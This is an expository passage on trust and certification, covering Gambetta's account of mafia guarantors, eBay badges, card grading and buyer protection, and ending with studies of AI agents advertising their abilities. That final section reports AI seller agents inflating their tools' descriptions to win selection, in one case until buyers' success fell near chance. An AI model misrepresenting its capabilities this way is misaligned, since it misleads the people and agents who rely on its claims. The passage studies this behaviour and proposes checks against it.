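Gambetta gives several reasons why a guarantor prefers to back only a few sellers, even though making the whole market honest would let him collect fees from everyone. If buyers trusted the whole market, a seller could benefit from that trust without paying for it. The guarantor might also fail to watch every sale, and one bad horse sold without his knowledge would damage his reputation. Finally, buyers might credit a good purchase to the seller's own honesty and start trusting him directly, which would put the guarantor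 out of business. The guarantor therefore sells trust as a "positional good", one that a seller can enjoy only if other sellers lack it. Sellers without a guarantor then gain more by finding their own than by offering better horses.

The coachman also recalled that the same man had once helped him sell a blind horse as a sound one. The buyer may have been a stranger whose business was not worth protecting. Gambetta also suggests that a mafioso gains from "regulated injections of distrust", because cheating somebody who has no protection reminds everyone else why they pay for it.

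The certifier in the worked model has the same interest. Suppose he can charge honest parties at most what they gain by using him rather than trading without him. The table gives his best fee and his income among 1,000 people.

| Honest share of the population | Payment without him | His best fee | His income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 9,000 |
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 16,000 |
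| 67% | 60 | 40 | 20,000 |
| 50% | 20 | 50 | 15,600 |

The certifier's income peaks when a third of the population are bluffers. If there are fewer, honest parties hardly need him, and if there are more, he has too few honest customers. If he drove out every bluffer for good, he would lose all his income. A legitimate certifier has the same incentive but fewer ways to act on it.

Gambetta calls his analysis tentative. It rests on one coachman's complaint, which is a narrow basis, though he reports that later accounts of southern Italy agree with it. Those accounts would also explain why the system lasts, because each buyer and seller acts sensibly by seeking protection, even though the region gets more cheating, poorer goods and many murders.

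### Ratings and certificates together

An online marketplace has more reason than a mafioso to want every seller trusted, since it gains from a larger volume of trade. It also sees far more of its sellers' conduct than any buyer does. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2014), in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, studied the "top-rated seller" badge on eBay's British site. eBay judged all sellers by the same criteria, which avoids the problem of sellers choosing whether to apply for a seal. Sellers gained and lost the badge abruptly, so Elfenbein and colleagues could compare identical items the same seller had listed at the same price with and without it. They made 1.6 million such comparisons across nearly 23,000 sellers.

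The badge raised the chance of a sale by 7 per cent. Its effect was about 50 per cent larger in product categories where badges were rare than in those where they were common, which fits the idea that buyers learn more from a badge that few sellers can earn. The effect was also 45 per cent larger for sellers with short feedback records than for those with long ones, so a certificate helps a seller less as their track record grows.

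Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, collected 960,029 fixed-price eBay listings of Pokémon cards from 60,386 sellers. Sellers had paid a professional firm to grade the card in 4 per cent of the listings, had described its condition as good themselves in 33 per cent, and made no claim in the rest. Sellers with strong feedback tended to rely on their own descriptions, especially for cheap cards. Paid grading was most common among sellers with weak feedback and expensive cards. A better reputation raised the price of self-graded cards but not of professionally graded ones.

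Kido and Ohtsubo explain this pattern with a model in which a seller loses part of his reputation if he gives a false description and pays a fee if he gets a certificate. Suppose a card is worth $100 in top condition and nothing otherwise, 30 per cent of cards are in top condition, and a certificate costs $20. A card with no claim about its condition sells for $30. A seller who lies and is believed gains $70, so buyers can trust his word completely if a lie would cost him more than that in future sales.

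Suppose a trading card is worth $100 in top condition and $30 otherwise, and grading costs $20. If lying about a card's condition would cost a seller less than the $70 difference, owners of bad cards lie just often enough that lying gains them nothing. The price of an ungraded card described as top condition is then $30 plus the cost of a lie. A seller who would lose $60 by lying can sell an honestly described card for $90, which beats the $80 he would keep after paying for a grade. A seller who would lose only $40 can get $70 without a grade, so he pays the grader. Grading is worth paying for when a lie would cost the seller less than $50. For a card worth $1,000 in top condition and $300 otherwise, that threshold rises to $680, which is why even sellers with good reputations have their most valuable cards graded.

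In the model, a newcomer can also get stuck. If a lie would cost a seller less than $20, fewer than half of the claims from sellers like him are true, and lies damage their reputations faster than honest sales improve them. Paid grading lets the owner of a good card prove its quality and build a record until buyers accept his word. Kido and Ohtsubo have not tested this prediction because they observed each listing only once and did not follow sellers over time. A grade also certifies only the card, so a bluffer who never posts the parcel can advertise a photograph of somebody else's graded card.

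A marketplace can protect buyers by refunding those who are cheated. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2016) found in *Reputation and Regulations* that buyers paid a smaller premium for eBay's reputation badge after the site added such protection. Sellers' quality rose, and low-quality sellers left at a higher rate. But Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013) argue in *More Trusting, Less Trust?* that protection makes buyers more trusting, which can attract dishonest sellers and encourage more cheating. In their data from Eachnet, a Chinese site similar to eBay, stronger protection led to less favourable evaluations.

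The difference may depend on who pays for the refunds. A buyer with $40 to gain and $60 to lose needs at least 60 per cent of sellers to be honest. If the site refunds half of her loss, she needs only 43 per cent, so she accepts offers from a worse pool. This helps a bluffer if he keeps his $60. If the site takes the money back from him, he gains nothing, and the refund works like a deposit.

### Software agents that advertise their abilities

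AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, now hire one another through public directories. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, points out that a typical listing includes an agent's skills but not how often it succeeds. An agent that is right 55 per cent of the time can publish the same listing as one that is right 92 per cent. The weaker agent need not be lying, since a language model can be confidently wrong about its own ability.

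In Mittal's model, *g* is what a weak agent gains by passing as a strong one, and *c* is the extra cost of keeping up the pretence. If listings are free and nobody checks them, every agent claims the skill, callers trust them all equally, and no developer has a reason to pay for reliability. Strong and weak agents separate if *c* is greater than *g*, provided that strong agents can still afford to prove themselves. This is Spence's condition, with tests in place of education. A caller can raise *c* by setting a task whose answer she already knows, checking the agent's past results, or asking for a third party's evaluation. Past results help only if an agent cannot shed a bad record by changing its name.

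Mittal simulates agents with invented reliabilities of 55 and 92 per cent and reports no measurements of real ones. In the simulation, the share of tasks done correctly jumps from about 65 to 92 per cent as *c* passes *g*. Without checks, reliability falls to about 55 per cent, and a job that passes through five agents succeeds only about 5 per cent of the time.

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when sellers write their own listings. They ran ten real data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram on every test item, so they knew which questions each tool could answer. AI agents then played the sellers and buyers. Each seller agent could rewrite its tool's description before every round, and its only instruction was to get the tool chosen more often. Buyer agents saw only the descriptions.

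Tang and colleagues tested sellers running on five AI models. With every model, sellers promised more and more, including data that their tools usually failed to return. With four of the models the exaggeration stayed mild, and buyers' success rate never ended more than seven percentage points below where it started. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied one another until their descriptions no longer distinguished the tools. Buyers mostly took the first tool listed, and their success rate fell from 89 to about 30 per cent on Amazon, where choosing at random would have given 28 per cent, and from 77 to 40 per cent on Instagram.

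In a shorter rerun on Amazon, Gemini 3.8 Flash exaggerated only mildly when one added sentence asked sellers to claim only what their tools return. But the seller's owner writes the instructions and may leave that sentence out. When exaggeration was mild, only the seller agents' restraint protected buyers, much as some people's dislike of lying protects those who trust them.

Mittal proposes that a third party run a public test on the agent and publish a signed record. Anyone could repeat the test and expose a fabricated result, so the tester would act more like a notary than a judge. The tester could also post a deposit and forfeit it if a repeat showed that it had inflated the score. Mittal concedes that a colluding tester and seller would still profit until callers had seen enough bad results, and that repeating a test doesn't reveal whether the tester chose easy questions. The seller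 may also replace the model behind the listing after the test, so a certificate has to expire whenever the model changes.

Tang and colleagues suggest that the marketplace should do the vouching. It sees every tool run, so it could display what each tool actually returns next to what its seller claims. Unlike TRUSTe, it would not depend on sellers to apply or to describe themselves honestly. Tang and colleagues did not test whether buyer agents would use those records.
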